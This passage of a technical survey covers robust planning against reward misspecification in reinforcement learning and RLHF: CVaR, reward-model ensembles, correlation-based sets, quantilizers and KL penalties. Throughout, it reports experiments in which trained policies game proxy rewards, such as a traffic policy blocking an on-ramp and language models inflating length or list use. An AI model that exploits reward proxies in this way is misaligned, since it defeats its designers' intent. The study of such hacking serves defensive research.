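All three rules choose A. None needs to mix A and B, because planning with a single combined reward never requires randomisation. Taking the lowest score for each option is the same as planning against the smallest box that contains the list. That box includes a reward that gives both A and B their lowest scores, although neither model does. Planning against the box guarantees only 0.6, and a shared error that lowered A to 0.4 would still fall outside it.

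Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\Big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big),$$

where $r_i$ is member $i$'s score for an option and $\beta$ is a positive constant. A large $\beta$ gives the average and a $\beta$ near zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with variance $v$, the formula gives the average minus $v/(2\beta)$. With only a few members, subtracting a large multiple of the variance can put the combined score below every member's score, which Hahami and colleagues consider unjustified. In the example this happens to A once the multiple exceeds 2.5, and above 3.1 the planner switches to C. The formula treats each option separately, so it cannot use the fact that Model 1's high score for A comes with a low score for B.

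The box can still work better than a list that is too short. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, based only on the environments the designer had in mind. The method gives a candidate for the true reward high probability if the written reward produces behaviour that the candidate rates as good in those environments. It then samples rewards from this posterior and plans for the worst sample.

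One test used a grid world in which the designer forgot about lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map added 5% lava. In the hardest version, the robot could not detect lava directly. It saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Because the training map had no lava, some of the sampled rewards penalised it heavily. A robot that planned for the worst sample entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the written reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

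Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared finding one worst sample for the whole path with finding a separate worst sample at every step. The stepwise version, in effect a box, was substantially more robust. They suggest this is because it can use a different bad sample for each kind of terrain, whereas the whole-path version needs one sample that is bad for all of them. If five unfamiliar terrains are each bad in an independent 10% of samples, a few dozen samples will usually include a bad one for each terrain, but only one sample in 100,000 is bad for all five. The drawback is that the stepwise robot also avoids unfamiliar things that may be good. As with other max-min planning, the result depended on the reference point for the rewards, and comparing each path with average behaviour on the training map worked best.

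### Averaging over the worst samples

Another drawback of planning for the single worst posterior sample is that the policy becomes more cautious as the designer draws more samples, even though the designer's uncertainty stays the same. If a policy's return is normally distributed across the posterior, the lowest of five samples is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 1,000 is 3.24 below it.

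Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, avoids this by averaging the returns over a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the worst samples. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use it to plan with rewards inferred from demonstrations. They prefer it to value at risk, the return at the edge of the worst fraction, because value at risk ignores how bad the outcomes beyond that edge are and is NP-hard to optimise. If sample $i$ has probability $p_i$, usually $1/N$, the policy with the highest CVaR solves

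$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q},\ \sigma,\ z\ge0}\ \sigma-\frac1\varepsilon\sum_i p_i z_i \quad\text{subject to } z_i\ge\sigma-\langle\mu,r_i\rangle \ \text{for every } i .$$

At the optimum, $\sigma$ is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction of samples, and $z_i$ is how far the return under sample $i$ falls below $\sigma$. The last term must have a minus sign. The paper's appendix has a plus sign, which would make the objective unbounded.

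The program also handles fractions that don't correspond to a whole number of samples. With ten equally likely samples and $\varepsilon = 25\%$, it averages the three worst returns, giving the third-worst half the weight of the other two. In the lecture slides *Safe RL*, Petrik (2023) warns that the common shortcut of averaging every return up to the cutoff is incorrect for discrete samples.

CVaR is itself a worst case over a reward set. By linear-programming duality,

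$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\mu)=\min_{q}\Big\{\sum_i q_i\langle\mu,r_i\rangle\ :\ \sum_i q_i=1,\ \ 0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\varepsilon}\Big\}.$$

The set consists of all weighted averages of the samples in which no sample $i$ gets more than $1/\varepsilon$ times its original probability $p_i$. At $\varepsilon=1$ it contains only the posterior mean. When $\varepsilon$ is no larger than the smallest $p_i$, the set is the whole convex hull, and CVaR equals the minimum over the list. If Models 1 and 2 are equally likely, the planner chooses A for $\varepsilon$ above 89% and the even mixture for anything lower.

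Brown et al. also let the designer maximise $\lambda$ times the mean return plus $1-\lambda$ times CVaR. This scales the set about the posterior mean by a factor of $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda$ changes only the set's size, whereas $\varepsilon$ can also change its shape.

Brown and colleagues' first experiment modelled a factory deciding when to replace machine parts. The model had four states of wear and two actions, replacing parts or doing nothing. The cost of doing nothing was low on average but could be very high for old machines. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and computed CVaR as the average return over the worst 1%, or 20 samples. The policy that maximised mean return never replaced anything. The policy that maximised CVaR always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so in the two middle states. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ slightly lowered expected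 return but greatly improved returns in the worst 1%.

In the second experiment, an agent saw one demonstration in a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator stayed on white cells, so the penalty for red cells remained unclear. With 2,000 posterior samples and $\varepsilon=5\%$, the agent took a shortcut through a red cell when it maximised the CVaR of the return, because some samples penalised white cells too. When it maximised the CVaR of the gain over the demonstrator, it avoided every red cell. Both policies did better across the posterior than those from two earlier methods, but they had been optimised for that posterior, so the comparison does not test whether the posterior was right.

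The linear program is practical for medium-sized problems. Solving it for a grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop. Getting the samples can take longer, since standard Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations solve a planning problem for every sample they consider. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous problems with unknown dynamics by replacing the linear program with gradient steps.

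### Ensembles of reward models for language models

A language model can give far too many answers for a linear program to cover them all, so developers usually combine the members' scores for each answer separately. In the first systematic study of this approach, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model replaced the human raters, labelling the training comparisons and later scoring the results. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

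The first test used best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, in which the true reward falls as the learned one rises, but taking the minimum score or subtracting the variance from the average prevented it.

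In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. However, the setup favoured ensembles in one respect, because the simulated rater was also the judge, so the tests could not reveal a bias that human raters share.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. They then compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Summaries chosen by best-of-$n$ beat the starting policy's on an average of 85.3% of prompts with a single reward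 model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

Comparisons do not determine the zero level of each member's rewards, and these levels can decide which member has the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had to align them before taking a minimum. They added a small training penalty that pulled the two rewards in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

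Even separate pretraining did not remove errors shared by all members. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and lost numbers and other details when it was for factual accuracy. The ensemble rewarded these changes because all five members did.

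*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) supports this mixed verdict. It proves that when a policy is trained on the average of $n$ independently trained reward models, its true reward approaches a limit at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. The limit is the true reward from training on the average of infinitely many such models. If the models have no common bias, this is as good as training on the true reward. Otherwise, adding models brings the policy closer to the one that the common bias favours. The paper reports no experiments on ensembles, on the grounds that their effect is well established.

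*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using the judgements of several evaluators instead of one as the reward. The reward became smoother, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy fell, as it did with a single evaluator. Using several evaluators removed noise but not the errors they shared.

Ensembles are still used as baselines and as parts of newer methods. Liu and colleagues use one as a baseline for their correlation-based set, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares its method with five-member ensembles, after rescaling each member's scores to a common range. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains ensemble members on different parts of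 the data and takes the lowest reward for each answer.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less compute because their members share most of one network. It reports that earlier work got better protection from giving each member small trainable adapters throughout the network than from varying only the output layer. Merging the members' weights into one model takes even less compute to run, but it leaves no disagreement from which to calculate a penalty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that the best method varies from case to case. The comparison deliberately excludes policy training, so it does not show which method would produce the best policy.

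### How many members, and how to find shared errors

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, adding a fourth member brought a noticeable improvement, and adding a fifth brought little more. Five members may be enough to estimate an average, but they are too few to estimate a variance reliably. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of 71%. By the same formula, reducing that error to 20% would take 51 members. CVaR also needs a long list, because with five equally likely members the worst 5% is just the worst member.

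The lowest return across a set of five rewards is not a strong guarantee of a policy's true return. If the five rewards and the true reward are independent draws from the same distribution, a policy chosen before the draws has a one-in-six chance of earning less under the true reward than under any of the five. The chance can be higher for the robust policy, because the planner chooses it to do well on those five.

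When members make similar errors, the ensemble contains less information than its size suggests. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of members,

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho},$$

where $J$ is the actual number and $\rho$ is the average correlation between different members' errors on the same answer. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no ensemble, however large, is worth more than two. The error that remains matters more as the search widens. Under their assumptions, the expected amount by which the ensemble overrates the answer it selects from $K$ candidates has an upper limit that grows like $\sqrt{\log K}$. Going from 64 candidates to 12,500 raises that limit by about half.

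Disagreement between members cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose every member overrates answers written as lists by the same amount. They would give the same scores if people really did prefer lists by that amount. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that, without outside information or further assumptions, it is impossible to tell from the scores whether they reflect a shared error or a real difference in quality. Even a large variance penalty therefore gives no protection against such an error.

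The designer needs an outside measure of quality, and one may not be enough. If a stronger judge stands in for the true reward, its mistakes enter every member's estimated error and look like an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The designer calculates the members' errors against each measure separately and takes the covariance between the two sets of results. The measures' mistakes cancel on average, leaving the covariance of the members' own errors. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge model, because two similar language models may make the same mistakes.

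Eisenstein and colleagues' results show why independence matters. They judged their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data and with a language model that had no exposure to those data, and they detected more reward hacking with the language model. They also found shared errors by comparing simple properties of the outputs, such as length and how often they used lists, with the preference data. A designer who finds a shared error this way can add to the list a reward that penalises it, as Model 3 does for A and B.

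## Sets tied to a reference policy

People usually compare the outputs of some existing policy, so a reward learned from their choices tends to be accurate for what that policy does and can be badly wrong elsewhere. A set tied to a reference policy always reflects this pattern because it limits the reward's error only on what the reference policy does, whereas boxes, ellipsoids and lists reflect it only if the designer builds it in.

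### Correlation under the reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a nominal reward a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the state-action pairs the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. They prefer this to a limit on the error at each pair because they found that, in realistic cases, the two rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the nominal reward earns a lower true return than the reference policy.

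One example is a simulated motorway junction where a few self-driving cars influence the traffic. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed, and the two are correlated in ordinary driving. A policy trained only for speed blocked the on-ramp so that cars already on the motorway could move freely. Its true return was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the reference policy, which imitated human drivers.

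Blocking a ramp is something human drivers almost never do, which suggests penalising a policy for going where the reference does not. Let $\mu_0$ be the occupancy measure of the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\mu_0(s,a)\left(\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right)^2$$

is zero if the two policies spend their time identically and grows quickly if the new policy favours pairs that are rare under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

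$$\frac{\text{gain in true return}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac1\rho\left(\frac{\text{gain in nominal return}}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where both gains are over the reference policy, and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises the nominal return minus $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. It estimates the ratio $\mu/\mu_0$ with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart.

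Language-model developers usually penalise changes in action probabilities instead. This didn't work in a task with a simulated diabetes patient, where the nominal reward prioritised saving money on insulin. The best penalty on action probabilities gave a true return of −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. Slightly smaller doses barely change the action probabilities, but over time they take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true return to choose each penalty's strength, so these figures show what the methods can achieve with ideal tuning.

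### The worst correlated reward

ORPO still optimises one nominal reward. Liu and colleagues instead let the true reward be any function with correlation $\rho$ and solve the max-min problem over that set. They use Lagrange multipliers, but splitting each quantity into uncorrelated parts gives the same answer with less algebra.

Let $z$ be the nominal reward after shifting and scaling it to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and write $\mathbb{E}_0$ for an average over the pairs that policy visits. Suppose the true reward has mean $M$ and standard deviation $V$ there. Every reward in the set then has the form

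$$r = M + V\big(\rho\, z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; e\big),$$

where $e$ has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with $z$. The adversary chooses only $e$.

Let $w = \mu/\mu_0$ be the density ratio and $g = \langle\mu,z\rangle$ the policy's normalised nominal return. Since $\langle\mu,r\rangle = \mathbb{E}_0[w\,r]$ and $w$ has mean 1,

$$\langle\mu,r\rangle = M + V\Big(\rho\, g + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\mathbb{E}_0[(w-1)\,e]\Big).$$

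Now split the change in visits into a part that follows the nominal reward and a remainder, $w - 1 = g\,z + d$, where $d$ has no correlation with $z$. The squares add up, so $\chi^2 = g^2 + \mathbb{E}_0[d^2]$. Because $e$ has no correlation with $z$ either, only the remainder matters to the adversary, whose best choice is $e = -d/\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_0[d^2]}$. The worst-case return is therefore

$$M + V\Big(\rho\, g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}\Big).$$

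The adversary lowers rewards where the policy goes more often than the nominal reward alone explains. Fixing the variance exactly makes the set non-convex, but replacing it with its convex hull would not change the penalty. $M$ and $V$ do not affect the choice of policy. With $M=0$ and $V=1$, the formula gives the guaranteed gain over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward, so the reference scores 0.

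This is the best guarantee that the correlation alone can support. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ORPO's bound is never higher. The two always have the same sign, however, because both are positive exactly when

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{\chi^2}} > \sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

So the two methods agree on which policies are sure to beat the reference, and differ only in how they rank them.

### Where the reference policy rarely goes

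The same algebra shows how wrong a single reward can be. If the reference policy spends a share $\mu_0(s,a)$ of its time on a pair, the reward there can fall below the centre of the set by up to

$$V\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1 - z(s,a)^2}.$$

For a rare pair, the largest possible error is roughly $V\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ divided by the square root of the pair's share of visits. If the reference policy visits a pair once in a million steps, an error there barely affects the correlation, so the error can be almost 1,000 standard deviations when $\rho$ is small. A policy that spent 1% of its time on that pair could lose about 10 standard deviations of return.

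If the reference policy never visits a state-action pair, the reward there doesn't affect the mean, the variance or the correlation. The adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low, so any policy that visits the pair has a worst-case return of minus infinity. The exact robust policy therefore visits only pairs that the reference visits. If the reference never played B, the robust policy wouldn't try it, however high the estimate of B's reward.

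Liu and colleagues also solve a linear version in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. An unvisited pair's reward then depends on the same weights as the rewards of visited pairs, so it can't fall without limit if the visited pairs are varied enough to determine every weight.

### Three options and a uniform reference

Suppose the reference policy plays A, B and C equally often. The estimates 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.216, so the normalised rewards are 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. Always playing A has $\chi^2 = 2$. At $\rho=0.9$ its guaranteed gain is

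$$0.9\times0.926 - 0.436\times\sqrt{2-0.857} = 0.37 .$$

| Policy | Normalised nominal return $g$ | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed gain, $\rho=0.9$ | Guaranteed gain, $\rho=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 2.00 | 0.37 | −0.61 |
| A and B equally | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 56% A, 44% B | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| C | −1.39 | 2.00 | −1.37 | −0.80 |
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Playing A alone is sure to beat the reference only if the correlation is above 0.76, while an even mixture of A and B needs a correlation above 0.19. The robust policy is the 56–44 mixture at every positive correlation up to 0.98. The ellipsoid with independent errors gave almost the same mixture, but that is a coincidence. Maximising ORPO's objective would give 64% A at $\rho=0.9$, which guarantees 0.60 compared with the robust mixture's 0.65, and almost exactly the robust mixture at $\rho=0.4$.

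The 56–44 mixture does so well because it has no penalty. It changes the reference's visits exactly in proportion to the normalised nominal reward, so $d=0$. Its true gain, in standard deviations, is therefore exactly 0.72 times the correlation, whatever true rewards the adversary picks. A lower correlation shrinks the gain but gives the planner no reason to switch policies.

A negative correlation turns that gain into a loss. If A and B share a flaw that makes both estimates 0.6 too high, the true rewards are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. Their correlation with the estimates is −0.76, so no set with a positive $\rho$ contains these rewards. The mixture then earns 0.36, less than the reference's 0.40 and C's 0.50.

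Larger problems may have no such penalty-free policy, because the policy controls only some of what the nominal reward measures. A language model chooses answers but not prompts. If some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the answer, the adversary can put the whole correlation into differences between prompts and leave none between answers to the same prompt. For a sure gain, more than $1-\rho^2$ of the nominal reward's variance must therefore lie within prompts, which is more than 84% at $\rho=0.4$. Comparisons of answers to the same prompt don't determine how rewards differ between prompts, so a designer would do better to subtract each prompt's average score before measuring the correlation.

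### Experiments in five tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the max-min method on the same kinds of task that Laidlaw and colleagues used: traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, a grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model. They trained every policy on the nominal reward alone. The table gives the gain in true return over the reference policy and the worst-case gain, both in standard deviations under the reference. The worst-case figures exclude time spent in pairs that the reference never visits.

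| Task and correlation used | Measure | Original ORPO | ORPO with longer ratio training | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 0.3 | True | 16.91 | 10.26 | 12.70 | 16.46 |
| | Worst case | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic, 0.7 | True | −1.04 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 3.65 |
| | Worst case | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Insulin, 0.9 | True | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 | – |
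| | Worst case | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Tomatoes, 0.4 | True | 6.28 | 4.00 | 4.56 | – |
| | Worst case | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| Language model, 0.4 | True | 8.30 | – | 5.38 | – |
| | Worst case | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

Max-min training had the best worst case in four of the five tasks, often by a wide margin. But every worst-case figure in the table is negative, and the reference policy scores 0, so copying the reference would have beaten all of these policies on the method's own objective. None of them is therefore guaranteed to improve on the reference. An exact solution would score at least 0, so training stopped well short of one. Every max-min policy did beat the reference on true returns, although the original ORPO did even better in the traffic, tomato and language-model tasks.

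Much of the difficulty lies in estimating the density ratio. In the original ORPO code, the discriminator's loss in the traffic task stayed near 1.4, the loss from guessing (2 ln 2). At that loss, the estimated ratio is about 1 everywhere, which penalises almost nothing. With many more training steps, the loss fell below 0.2. ORPO's worst case then improved in all four tasks where it uses a discriminator, and in traffic the share of time spent in pairs unseen under the reference fell from 0.038% to 0.018%. True returns rose in the pandemic and insulin tasks but fell in the other two. Liu and colleagues prove an error bound for the ratio that shrinks slowly with more data, at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

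The linear version did best when the worst case ranged only over weighted sums of the nominal reward's own features. It scored 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, the only positive guarantees in the study. These scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues instead used the true reward's features, which include two that the nominal reward lacks, commute time and political cost. The general max-min policy stayed at −0.06 and −1.11. The linear version was still well ahead in the pandemic task, but it no longer guaranteed a positive score in either task, as one would expect when a feature list is incomplete.

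Liu and colleagues present the worst-case feature weights as a way to find weak points in a reward. In traffic, for example, headway (the gap between vehicles) gets the largest weight for most policies. These weights need careful interpretation because the algorithm computes them after transforming the features to be uncorrelated, and each transformed feature can mix several of the originals.

The language model experiment also included a baseline that averages five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds. On the original scale, the true return was 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.12 for the ensemble, 16.32 for max-min and 16.51 for ORPO. The ensemble had the highest nominal return but improved true return the least of the three trained policies. However, its reward models shared their pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues had already found that such ensembles perform worse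 than those whose members are pretrained separately.

The correlation came from a search over 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, which kept the value whose policy had the best worst-case return. This rule compares scores from different sets, and a higher correlation makes the set less demanding for any policy with a positive normalised nominal return. In the insulin task it selected 0.9, with a true return of −48,200, although 0.8 gave −33,300. The choice of correlation affected whether the policy beat the reference. In traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced policies that did, and in the insulin task every value up to 0.6 did worse. The losses at low settings point to inexact training more than to a badly shaped set, because low settings should in theory be safe. A policy that is sure to gain at a low correlation is also sure to gain at any higher one.

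A designer who knows the true rewards for some of the pairs that the reference policy visits can estimate the correlation directly. Liu and colleagues suggest computing Fisher's standard confidence interval and planning for its lower end. With 100 labelled pairs and a measured correlation of 0.4, the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.55.

### Quantilizers and hidden costs

Another set applies when the designer doesn't know what the nominal reward leaves out, but has watched the reference policy long enough to believe that its hidden costs are small on average. The possible rewards are then $\hat r - c$, where the cost $c$ is never negative and averages at most $\kappa$ under the reference policy.

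To hurt a policy most, the adversary puts the entire cost on the pair with the highest density ratio, so the penalty is

$$\kappa\,\max_{s,a}\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} .$$

With a single state, the best policy for a given limit on this ratio is a quantilizer. It ranks the options by nominal reward, takes the best ones until they make up a fraction $q$ of the reference policy's choices, and picks among them in the reference policy's proportions. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference policy, so the expected hidden cost is at most $\kappa/q$. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog post *New paper* (2015) introduced the idea, which Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, proposed as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a goal that doesn't cover everything their operators care about.

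With the uniform reference, $q=\tfrac13$ means always playing A, $q=\tfrac23$ means mixing A and B equally, and $q=1$ means copying the reference. Their worst-case returns are $1-3\kappa$, $0.95-1.5\kappa$ and $0.8-\kappa$. The robust policy plays A while $\kappa$ is below 0.033, mixes A and B equally between 0.033 and 0.3, and copies the reference above 0.3. Unlike the correlation set, this set can contain the flaw that A and B share, because a loss of 0.6 on each gives an average loss of 0.4 under the reference. A designer who allowed for this flaw would set $\kappa$ to 0.4, and the robust policy would then copy the reference.

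### KL regularisation as a reward set

The most common way to keep a language model near its reference is to subtract $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its reward. Several papers interpret such penalties as protection against changed rewards, among them *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) and *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), which deals with entropy bonuses, the case of a uniform reference. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) brings this work together by describing regularised training as a game against an imagined adversary who changes the reward. For one state, the KL penalty implies the same kind of error set as an entropy bonus, but with the average taken under the reference policy. It contains the errors $u$ with

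$$\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{-u/\tau}\big] \le 1 .$$

The robust policy chooses each option in proportion to $\mu_0\,e^{\hat r/\tau}$. With $\tau=0.2$ and the uniform reference, it plays A 59% of the time, B 36% and C 5%. The adversary then lowers A's reward by 0.115 and B's by 0.015 and raises C's by 0.385, so that all three options are worth 0.885. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* proves that, in general, the worst-case change to each action's reward equals the action's advantage, which is how much the action's value exceeds the policy's value in that state.

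A KL penalty on action probabilities, like an entropy bonus, does not protect against a flaw that makes every reward in a state too high. This helps explain the insulin result, where the problem was states with dangerous glucose levels rather than the choice of dose within a state.

The three sets also differ in how fast they give up on rare behaviour and in what happens as the designer becomes less certain.

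| Set | Largest fall for a pair with small reference share $p$ | One-in-a-million pair | Robust policy as uncertainty grows (one state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation $\rho$ | about $V\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/\sqrt p$ | about $1{,}000\,V\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ | Keeps the same mixture while $\rho$ stays positive |
| Hidden costs averaging $\kappa$ | $\kappa/p$ | $1{,}000{,}000\,\kappa$ | Moves in steps, then copies the reference exactly |
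| KL penalty $\tau$ | $\tau\ln(1/p)$ | $13.8\,\tau$ | Approaches the reference smoothly without reaching it |

The middle column shows why a language model under a KL penalty can still drift into nonsense. A very unlikely answer needs only a moderately inflated score to be worth giving. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test, training without a penalty lowered the true return from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94 with less variation between seeds. The gap is small, which suggests that a well-tuned KL penalty was enough in that test. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that chi-squared penalties on occupancy worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on action probabilities, which helps a designer who cannot tune against the true reward.

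## Building the set from preference comparisons

A designer who has preference comparisons can calculate an ellipsoid's covariance matrix from the same data that produced the nominal reward. The matrix shows which reward differences the comparisons determine well and which they barely constrain.

### From a fitted model to an ellipsoid

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r=\langle\theta,\phi\rangle$. A plain table of rewards is the special case in which each option has its own feature. For comparison $i$, let $x_i$ be the features of the option people chose minus the features of the other. With the noise scale of the Bradley–Terry model set to 1, the log-likelihood of the weights is

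$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_i \ln\!\big(1+e^{-\langle\theta,x_i\rangle}\big).$$

The nominal weights $\hat\theta$ maximise this function. Its curvature at the maximum measures how quickly other weights become implausible:

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top ,$$

where $p_i$ is the fitted probability of the choice people made. An even comparison adds the most, since $p(1-p)$ is then 0.25. A comparison that people settle the same way 95% of the time adds only 0.05, because a near-certain choice reveals little about how large the difference is.

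When data are plentiful, $H^{-1}$ approximates the covariance matrix of the errors in the weights. The ellipsoid of radius $\kappa$ is therefore the set of weights with $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\kappa^2$. The last step is to choose a baseline policy $\mu_0$. Writing $g=\bar\phi(\mu)-\bar\phi(\mu_0)$ for the difference in average features, the planner maximises the worst-case gain

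$$\langle\hat\theta,g\rangle-\kappa\sqrt{g^\top H^{-1}g}.$$

The baseline again removes uncertainty that is irrelevant to the decision. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing the actions reveals only the second weight, because the first cancels, so each action has an infinite penalty on its own. If the second action is the baseline, the first action's penalty is finite. As a rule of thumb, they recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

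Even then, the comparisons may leave some directions uncovered, in which case $H$ has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming in advance that the weights are not very large.

### A chain of comparisons

The margins of error in the running three-option example were given, but in this separate example they come from data. Suppose people compare A with B 100 times, B with C four times and A with C never, and both compared pairs come out close to even. Each comparison then adds about 0.25 to the curvature, for a total of 25 for A and B and 1 for B and C. The standard errors are one over the square roots of these totals, or 0.2 and 1.0. A and C are linked only through B, so the two variances add up to 1.04 and the standard error for A and C is 1.02.

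To give each reward its own interval, the designer can fix the zero level by centring the rewards so that they sum to zero.

| Quantity | Standard error |
|---|---|
| A minus B | 0.20 |
| B minus C | 1.00 |
| A minus C | 1.02 |
| A, centred | 0.36 |
| B, centred | 0.34 |
| C, centred | 0.67 |

The centred intervals for A and B don't show how precisely the data determine the difference between them. Nearly all the width of both intervals comes from uncertainty about C, because centring subtracts an average that includes C. The errors of A and B therefore have a correlation of 0.84, which a box ignores. In the box, A can be 0.36 too high while B is 0.34 too low, an error of 0.70 in a difference whose standard error is 0.20. A million more comparisons of A and B would reduce that 0.70 only to 0.67.

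This can change the decision. Suppose people chose A over B in 60 of the 100 comparisons, so that A's estimated lead is 0.41, and the designer currently uses B. A radius of 1.645 gives 95% confidence that a single difference is no lower than its bound. Under the ellipsoid with that radius, switching to A gains at least 0.07. Under a box of centred intervals widened by the same factor, switching could lose as much as 0.75, so the designer keeps B.

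Planning with the lower ends of the centred intervals and no baseline causes the opposite mistake. Suppose A and B tie, but C beats B in three of their four comparisons. C's estimated lead over B is 1.10, with a standard error of 1.15. But at radius 1, C's interval is only 0.38 wider than B's on each side, so the box planner chooses C at any radius up to 2.9. With the ellipsoid and B as the baseline, the planner stays with B once the radius exceeds 0.95. If B and C were equally good, C would win at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time.

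A designer can also use the chain to choose which comparisons to collect next. Dividing the same 104 comparisons evenly between the two pairs would give standard errors of 0.28, 0.28 and 0.39. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose whole batches this way, adding at each step the comparison that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the ellipsoid's volume. For a designer who only needs a good policy, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that it is more efficient to ask questions that narrow down which policies could be optimal than to learn as much as possible about the reward.

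### What the pessimistic estimator guarantees

The curvature formula relies on large samples. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for any number of comparisons $n$. Let $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, let $d$ be the number of features and let $B$ be a limit on the length of the weight vector. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

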